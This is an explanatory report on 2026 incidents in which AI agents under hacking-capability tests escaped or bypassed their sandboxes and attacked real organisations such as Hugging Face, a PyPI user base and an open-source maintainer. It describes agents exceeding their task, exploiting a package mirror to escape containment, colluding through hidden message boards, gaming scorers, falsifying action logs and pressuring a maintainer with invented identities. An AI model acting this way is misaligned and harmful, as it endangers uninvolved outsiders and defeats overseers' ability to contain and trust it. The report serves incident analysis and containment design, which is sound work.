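# Secure testing of AI models with hacking abilities: security standards, incident disclosure and government oversight

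## What are cyber capability evaluations, and why do they need isolation?

A cyber capability evaluation tests how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model can find and exploit security weaknesses in computer systems. Developers and government institutes usually run these tests before a model's release, and the results help them decide how strong its safeguards have to be. Testers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a command line, so that it can take many steps without a human directing each one. They then give it a target to attack.

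The target in a cyber capability evaluation is normally a mock-up in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to stop the code and agents inside it from reaching anything outside. In 2026, however, several tests reached real organisations. Agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that examines the most capable models under voluntary agreements, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

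### From single exploits to simulated networks

In the narrowest tests, the model must produce one exploit, meaning code or a series of actions that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorised access. ExploitBench gives the model a flaw and measures whether the model can build a complete exploit for it, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitGym, which OpenAI uses, also tests whether the model can find the flaw.

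Capture-the-flag exercises come from human hacking competitions. The organisers hide a short string of text, the flag, in a target system, and the player has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve the flag. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

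In a hypothetical beginner's task, the testers put a file of scrambled text into a fresh workspace. They tell the model that the file hides a flag and list the available tools. The model responds with a command, perhaps one that lists the files. Software around the model, called the scaffold, runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next command. After a few rounds, the model has identified the encoding, recovered the text and submitted a string. The scaffold compares the string with the stored answer, and the model passes if they match. It fails if it submits a wrong answer or if the budget runs out before it submits one.

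*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from nine jurisdictions ran tasks of this type. Their agents had a command line, a Python tool and a text editor, usually with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and up to ten attempts per task. A single attempt is weak evidence of what a model can do, because on 45 of the 79 tasks in the easier set, one of the two models passed some attempts and failed others. The scores come from 2025 models and are out of date, but a finding about tools is less dated. When the testers withdrew the command-line tool but left the underlying software in place, the agents generally got to the same functions through Python, so taking a tool off an agent's list does not remove the abilities it provided.

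UK AISI built cyber ranges because capture-the-flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time, with little realism and few signs of a defender (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). A range is a simulated network of machines, services and vulnerabilities in which the agent has to chain many steps together. The institute's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance of a corporate network to its full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them (UK AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). A second range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system.

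Some tests use real software and hardware instead of mock-ups. One is FrontierCyber, described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, whose targets contain no planted flaws. A model that succeeds can find a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker when someone exploits it. The test environment then contains a working exploit for products that other people use, which is a reason to isolate it even if the agent never tries to leave.

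### Who runs the tests

Developers do much of the testing themselves, on their own infrastructure and often on unreleased models. They also use outside testers, such as Irregular, a security company, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that also investigates what went wrong in other people's tests. OpenAI worked with METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to assess the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face case.

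UK AISI was set up in November 2023. It tests models with automated tasks and with what its *Our Research Agenda* calls expert probing, in which specialists work directly with a model to find the upper limit of its ability. Its American counterpart is CAISSI, the centre for testing frontier models at the US standards agency NIST. The centre was called CAISI until the US government replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. On 23 July 2026 the two bodies published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to UK AISI's summary, the model trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

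### Why testers switch the safeguards off

A public model refuses many hacking requests, and separate filters called classifiers block others. Testing the public product would measure these protections as well as the model's hacking skill. OpenAI therefore runs ExploitGym without its production classifiers to estimate the most a model can do. UK AISI, as a trusted partner, can disable developers' filters for the same purpose. There is a good case for this safeguards-off testing, because governments and developers need to know what an attacker could do with the model if its safeguards failed.

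For the same reason, UK AISI gave agents internet access. The institute explains in its incident report that a capable human attacker would have access, and that agents needed it to download tools. The same reasoning supports large token budgets. On The Last Ones, performance was still improving when UK AISI stopped at 100 million tokens, so a score obtained under a token budget is a lower bound on what a model can do.

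Open internet access is harder to justify. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* includes a statement from UK AISI confirming that its hardest range, Zero Energy, ran entirely offline. The range still separated strong models from weaker ones. An offline test may understate what an attacker with a search engine could do, but testers can often reduce the gap by stocking the range with tools in advance. Internet access is justified only if closing the remaining gap is worth the risk to outsiders.

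Switching off the filters also adds risk. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it believes, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. This is the company's judgement of its own product. If it is right, testing without those safeguards removed a layer of protection that would have stopped the intrusion, leaving the sandbox as the only barrier.

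### What a test environment consists of

A typical environment has several layers. Each run gets a container, which has its own files and programs but shares the core of the operating system with other containers on the same machine. The container often runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own complete operating system, so that an agent that breaks out of the container is still inside the virtual machine. (UK AISI now measures how well agents can break out of containers with SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark it introduced in March 2026.) Egress controls at the environment's boundary restrict what network traffic can leave and where it can go. The strictest use an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, and block all other outgoing traffic.

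Agents also need software while they work. In the environment OpenAI used before the July 2026 intrusion, every run had its own container with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. Separate controls governed the network. Packages came from a package mirror, an internal server that supplies copies of public software so that containers don't have to contact the public sources directly. Some workloads could read web pages through a cache, under central rules that were stricter for some workloads than for others.

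An environment like this is not air-gapped. An air-gapped system has no direct or indirect connection to outside networks, and a mirror that can reach the internet is an indirect connection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped through the mirror by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability in its software.

UK AISI used a different setup for the exercise that went wrong in July, which tested seven models in 122 runs on two ranges. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and UK AISI says no agent tried to break out of them. The sandbox protected the institute as designed, but its open internet connection left systems outside the institute exposed.

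### Guarding the weights and containing the agent

Two security aims are easy to confuse. One is to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters, so developers encrypt the weights and restrict access to them. The other is to prevent a running agent from acting on the outside world. That danger starts inside the developer's or tester's own systems, and the likely victims are outsiders who never agreed to be part of the test.

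Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists both "stricter isolation" and "checkpoint encryption" among the restrictions on one new model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights. Encrypting it protects against theft but does not stop an agent that is already running and can reach the internet. An outside tester that uses a model through the developer's servers holds no weights that could be stolen, but its agents can still attack third parties.

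The aims overlap because tight controls on outbound network traffic also help prevent theft of model weights. An AI agent could also steal weights itself, and UK AISI planned to test whether an AI system could do so by attacking a developer's infrastructure. But a developer can meet a demanding standard for protecting its weights and still run tests that endanger outsiders.

OpenAI distinguishes misuse by malicious users from unauthorised actions that a model takes with no malicious user involved, and it is concerned about the second risk during internal development as well as in released products. Refusals and account checks address misuse by customers. In a test with safeguards off, the refusals are gone and the staff are honest, so the remaining protections are containment, monitoring and the model's own training.

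### Why isolation became urgent in 2026

Weak containment mattered less while agents were poor hackers. UK AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Its test results show how little time it had to do so. No model could complete its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. UK AISI reported that a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time and became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It also reported that by May 2026 a newer checkpoint of the same model had finished that range in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A containment plan written for one checkpoint of a model can therefore be outdated by the next.

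These ranges were soft targets, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. OpenAI's results that summer concerned harder ones. In August OpenAI said that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in a coming model, GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it made the designation, its first at that level. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

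- it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention;
- it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

*Path to Astra* reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those problems in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In expert-led sessions, it also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular saw a sharp improvement too, though Astra failed to solve most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges and solved none in the top tier. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with stronger protections, as announced in its *Safety overview*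 (2026).

Skilled agents are more of a worry because they do not reliably keep to their task. In July UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Results for Astra vary between tests. OpenAI built decoy tests that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of them and Astra in none. Later in September UK AISI found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks by way of software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results may well be right, since the tests offered different opportunities to misbehave. A tester who does not know which opportunities the next task will contain cannot count on the model to stay within its task.

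The newest result, from 1 December 2026, is on Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates the network of a company with sensitive research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no planted route in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that the models solved it on first use.

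This result has limits. Nobody was defending the network, the testers had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and the design left out the cloud services that most organisations use. A configuration error in the range's router also gave the models access to internal services that they should have had to break into. Help Net Security lists the error among the caveats about capability, but it matters at least as much for containment. Specialists had spent months preparing the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed its security architecture, yet the agents still found an unintended gap. Because internet access was off, the gap led only to other parts of the simulation.

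The number of people who can run such tests is also likely to grow. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre expects openly downloadable models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months behind the leading models. UK AISI had earlier cautioned that its measurements of the lag did not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps in capability. If they do, anyone with enough computing power will be able to test a model with its safeguards off without asking a developer for access.

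## How did OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents taking OpenAI's ExploitGym test broke into live servers at Hugging Face. The agents had started in a sandbox with no direct internet access and got out through a software service that the sandbox relied on. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble with that service since late May. The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. METR's outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared the same day.

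### The sandbox and its shared service

OpenAI gave its containers an internal package mirror and, for some workloads, a web cache called WebCache as substitutes for the open internet. The mirror ran on Artifactory, JFrog's package manager. OpenAI also intended most agents to work alone, with no way to contact each other.

Artifactory undermined both kinds of isolation. It needed internet access to download packages, so any agent that could make it send other requests had internet access too. Many workloads also used the same copy of Artifactory, with the same credentials. OpenAI had provided these credentials so that agents could install software, but agents could also use them to exchange messages by leaving files in Artifactory, without hacking anything. As METR points out, the product isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate.

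### Warnings from May to July

Agents first wrote a file of their own to Artifactory on 20 April. Two training runs in May show why they did this. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent the impossible task of completing a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive without internet access. The agent tried to reach the files through Artifactory and failed, but left a file behind. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note asking other agents to upload it. Agents elsewhere found such notes the next day and began to add their own.

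On 26 May, agents reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, partly using information from the message board. The same day, other agents misused WebCache. They found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had accidentally exposed online, and used them to create a repository and a relay for web traffic on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity is connected to the July intrusion, but both substitutes for the open internet had failed more than six weeks before that intrusion.

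An internal team noticed some of this at around the same time, when it saw an agent using the message board, along with internet access that the rules did not allow. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The delay also affected training, because the research model behind most of the July attack was being trained while the message board and the unintended internet access were available.

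On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run exploited another flaw in Artifactory and turned the shared credentials into administrator credentials. The next day a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan for network services that accept connections. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not have to stop, and the decision to continue was the failure that day, since the problem had already been detected and correctly diagnosed.

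The run's heavy traffic knocked Artifactory offline late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes that suggested an administrator-level takeover. They shut down the compromised server and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July they had removed the shared credentials from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable functions they knew of. They had also brought a rebuilt server online, and the rebuild erased the message board.

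OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. The staff who handled the alert of 27 June had identified the board eight days before, but that knowledge evidently did not reach the people deciding what to fix. Their repairs closed known vulnerabilities but left agents with access to a shared service connected to the internet.

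OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July and, according to METR, launched at least tens of thousands of agents. The earliest run in METR's data began at around 21:00 UTC. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached an outside website. By that afternoon, agents were exchanging messages again, this time through folder names. Removing the shared credentials had not prevented this because the rebuilt Artifactory let users create folders without any credentials.

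### The intrusion of 11–13 July

On 9 July two agents independently took full control of the virtual machines that hosted their containers. When one of them tried to connect directly to the internet, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through Artifactory, a route the controls did not cover.

Outside the sandbox, agents used leaked credentials to store files in someone's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal says its own platform remained secure. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

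Early on 11 July an agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal production credentials, the keys to the company's live systems. About eleven and a half hours later, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They then went from control of a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters, or groups of linked machines, in under 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the agents:

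- ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets;
- gained full control of at least one production machine;
- obtained credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the internal messaging platform and the company's private network;
- downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data.

They also submitted a change to a private code repository, but it was closed without entering the product.

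OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack. Many of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but it suspects that some outside process ended the runs, since no agents had mentioned running out of budget. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### How OpenAI made the connection

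Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected.

Meanwhile, agents were attacking OpenAI's research infrastructure. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five hours later. In that time, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from a cloud storage service.

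On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored at Organization 1. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident, and disclosed its involvement the next day.

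The alert that led to this discovery was about the agents' activity against OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says that activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not targeted OpenAI's systems, the company might have learned of its role in the attack from Hugging Face.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They could question OpenAI's researchers and spoke with nine of them in some depth. They could not run the research model themselves.

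The transcripts were too long to read in full, many of them running to millions of tokens. The investigators therefore relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise them. This used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR reports that the analysis agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. It could not rule out that the analysis agents had misled the investigators. The findings on motives depend heavily on this analysis and are less certain than the basic counts.

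About 1,200 agents used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR attributes roughly 95% of the agents involved to the internal research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part or limited what they did. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none tried to. OpenAI could not rely on agents to report each other, even though some recognised the attack as wrong.

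OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July. The review did not cover the earlier training incidents, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the accuracy of its own report. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, but METR says that any removal important to its conclusions is disclosed in the text. A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called the terms "extremely restrictive".

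### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report describes the attack mainly as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR found that most of the agents it studied were trying to learn how the test was scored.

Within four hours, the agents had already found a way to cheat that worked across ExploitGym, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). It let them get the correct flags without solving the tasks. But after reading the published ExploitGym paper, they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. They hoped data on Hugging Face would help them get past this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

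METR analyzed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly aimed to understand or gain access to the scorer, and about 30 mainly aimed to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR warns that the two aims are hard to separate, but if its analysis is broadly right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

#### Impossible tasks

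Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This is strong evidence that agents looked for other routes because they were stuck. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability, according to METR.

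Removing the impossible tasks would probably have reduced the pressure to cheat. But a test of maximum ability has to include tasks that a model may fail, and its designers cannot always tell in advance which are impossible. A broken link can also create the same pressure in ordinary training, as it did in the spreadsheet task in May.

#### Reward hacking and persistence

OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a good score. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the test setup, copied the original and received a reward. OpenAI's later review found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, and that serious forms of unauthorised communication also increased.

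The training evidence comes only from OpenAI, and METR did not examine it, but it helps explain why so many agents responded to an obstacle in the same way. It also suggests that the containment failures in May and June did lasting damage, because a model that benefits from an open route during training can learn to look for similar routes later.

OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The company also allowed some agents to reason for far longer than its public products permit, and agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the message board. Agents on the board adopted each other's goals. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

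The agents' behaviour also depended on their setup. In a test built after the incident, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. This suggests that evaluators could reduce the risk with better instructions while leaving the hacking filters off. However, the figure comes from OpenAI's own experiment, and a lower rate still leaves some risk when tens of thousands of agents are running.

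#### Weak containment

Impossible tasks, training and persistence explain why the agents looked for a way out, but the agents could harm Hugging Face only because one existed. If Artifactory had held a fixed set of packages and had no internet connection, the same agents could still have cheated and attacked OpenAI's internal systems, but they could not have reached Hugging Face through it. Containment was therefore the failure that mattered most for outsiders.

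### Was it an ordinary security failure?

There is a good case that the incident resulted from mistakes security teams knew how to prevent long before AI agents existed. Many workloads shared one set of credentials, and a service open to untrusted code could reach the internet. Staff allowed a suspicious run to continue after an alert, then restarted testing two days after finding a serious compromise. Hugging Face users had left working credentials in public. OpenAI itself says that restricting access, separating systems and requiring strong authentication are as important as ever.

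The agents found at least five previously unknown flaws, three in Artifactory and two in Hugging Face's systems, with no human directing them. OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July might have held for some time against a human intruder who had to start again, but they failed within hours of the tests resuming because thousands of agents were searching for another route at once. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot". Familiar security measures could still have prevented the intrusion, but a test environment needs them in place before the agents start, since there may be little time to repair anything afterwards.

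### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system uses AI to examine agents' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. At the time, OpenAI ran such monitors on many training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

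The timing is plausible. The first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's production credentials came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so a page would have had to go out by the same time on 10 July. By then agents had been reaching the internet for two days and using the new message board for a day and a half. Their reasoning was also easy to read. METR found that the agents showed little interest in disguising it, although they tried hard to alter the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries.

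However, OpenAI has published no test results that would let outsiders check the claim, such as the monitor's false alarm rate. For its investigation, the company improved the monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. The monitor should therefore be good at spotting this attack, but that is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new one. METR did not check the claim because doing so was outside its remit.

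Even a timely alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. On 27 June staff received an alert, understood much of what was happening and let the run continue. On 5 July they found a more serious compromise, and two days later they were testing again. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff should have paused the June run if they had classed the port sweep as severe.

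## How did the other test failures of 2026 differ from one another?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face first had to exploit a flaw to get out of their sandbox. In most of the other cases disclosed in 2026, the agents already had internet access. Irregular's clients wrongly believed that their tests were offline, while UK AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. A later incident at OpenAI happened in training, outside any test of hacking ability. These failures need different fixes. Checking that the network was closed would have helped Irregular's clients, but not UK AISI, which knew that its network was open.

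### Tests that were offline only on paper

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. All six were capture-the-flag exercises in environments Irregular had built.

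The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a live connection. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the connection before the review.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In a longer analysis, published on 9 September, Anthropic adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

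In a different scenario, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. In the remaining run, an internal research model could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

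Anthropic says the models got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The open connection put outsiders at risk even without a new vulnerability of the kind OpenAI's agents had found.

Anthropic also missed a case in its July search. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found another set of runs with internet access. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The company says it found no further case of similar or greater severity.

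Irregular's other clients learned of their cases from Irregular, which notified OpenAI on 29 July. According to OpenAI (2026), its model attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Meta told reporters it was still investigating and would publish a full report. Meta also said that its case involved neither an escape from a secure test environment nor an advanced cyberattack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

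Google's case became public on 18 September, when the company confirmed a newspaper report that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Gemini guessed a password at one company, which shared its name with the fictional target, and entered the other two with credentials it had found in public repositories. But Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that all three companies shared names with fictional ones. The Hindustan Times version is more detailed and closer to Irregular's own description.

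### Did the Irregular cases share one cause?

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that every disclosure after Anthropic's of 30 July concerns the same underlying issue, which "originated from a single evaluation scenario". The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's production database. Irregular's engineers had made up the company's name, and their background check missed a little-known domain that matched it. The instructions included the internal addresses of the simulated target, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they targeted the real domain. In one instance, a model reached another site with a similar name and found credentials that someone had posted publicly.

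This account fits the OpenAI case, the Opus 4.7 runs and at least one of the Google break-ins, but not every incident. Anthropic says that its three July incidents came from three different scenarios, and neither the PyPI package nor the scan of 9,000 targets involved a shared name. Irregular describes attacks on one domain and one other site, while Google alone has confirmed three affected companies. Irregular also did not give the total number of incidents, one of the omissions behind the complaints in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

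The scenarios differed, but each test had an open internet connection even though the model's instructions described the test as offline. The matching name helps to explain why several models attacked the same company, but it would have done no harm on a closed network. A better name would not have kept Mythos 5 off PyPI.

Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that one misconfigured environment is a supplier-management problem, whereas four developers losing control of four models would be a capability problem. That is a good reason not to count the cases as four independent failures, but it does not excuse the developers. Anthropic accepts that both it and Irregular could have checked every internet path before the tests and watched the logs in real time. Its runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a reviewer would have had time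 to step in.

Irregular says such monitoring is hard because the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks the agent is supposed to make. This is a fair point about judging an agent's intentions, but it is a less persuasive defence of a test that was meant to be offline, where any connection to a public address is a fault, whatever the agent is doing with it.

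### How far were the models to blame?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to behave as its developer intends). In its written reasoning, Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation, and Anthropic took that as what the model believed. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Anthropic now faults the models for interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on, and for being willing to risk harm to complete the task.

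The change is based partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model from points in the original run and edited the evidence in front of it. Stronger signs that the internet was real led Mythos 5 to acknowledge possible harm more often, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions, one at a time and without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the results did contain signs that it was real.

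Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. A clearer prompt might therefore have helped with Opus 4.7, but done little for the other model.

The research model that stopped by itself may have looked like the best behaved of the three only by luck. When Anthropic reran parts of its transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. Google says that its safety measures worked, because Gemini stopped in all three instances, and that it had no need to announce the matter. But Gemini had already entered all three companies' systems before it stopped. Anthropic's reruns also show that stopping three times is weak evidence that Gemini would stop the next time.

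Newer models behave more safely, but not safely enough to replace containment. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these results apply to the real internet, but it believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

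### Internet access granted on purpose

UK AISI's July exercise compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Mythos 5, 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol, and 44 used the other five models. UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

Most of the 19 belong to one line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. A coincidence of names again played a part, because the agent had searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and the name of a repository matched a keyword from the range's theme. Neither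 that repository nor the people the agent targeted had any connection with UK AISI. A member of the public warned that the code was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it.

GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less serious. It reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and it made a server containing attack code accessible from the internet. OpenAI says the server did not work as intended and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it.

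#### The prompts and the missing monitoring

In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the range had no solution within the permitted scope. Impossible tasks had also led OpenAI's agents to look for other routes in the Hugging Face case. The prompt error cannot fully explain the agent's behaviour, because UK AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

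According to OpenAI, the prompt also did not explain how the agents could use their internet access, though it named the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet in Irregular's tests. But UK AISI's agents had at least a partial statement of scope and still went outside the range, which is a reason to doubt that such a statement is enough.

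UK AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff reviewed the agent's activity, found the attack on the open-source project, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. By then, outsiders had depended on their own caution for protection for three days.

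#### Why Mythos 5 went ahead

On 23 October UK AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. According to *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express, researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions up to that point, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. In some versions they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

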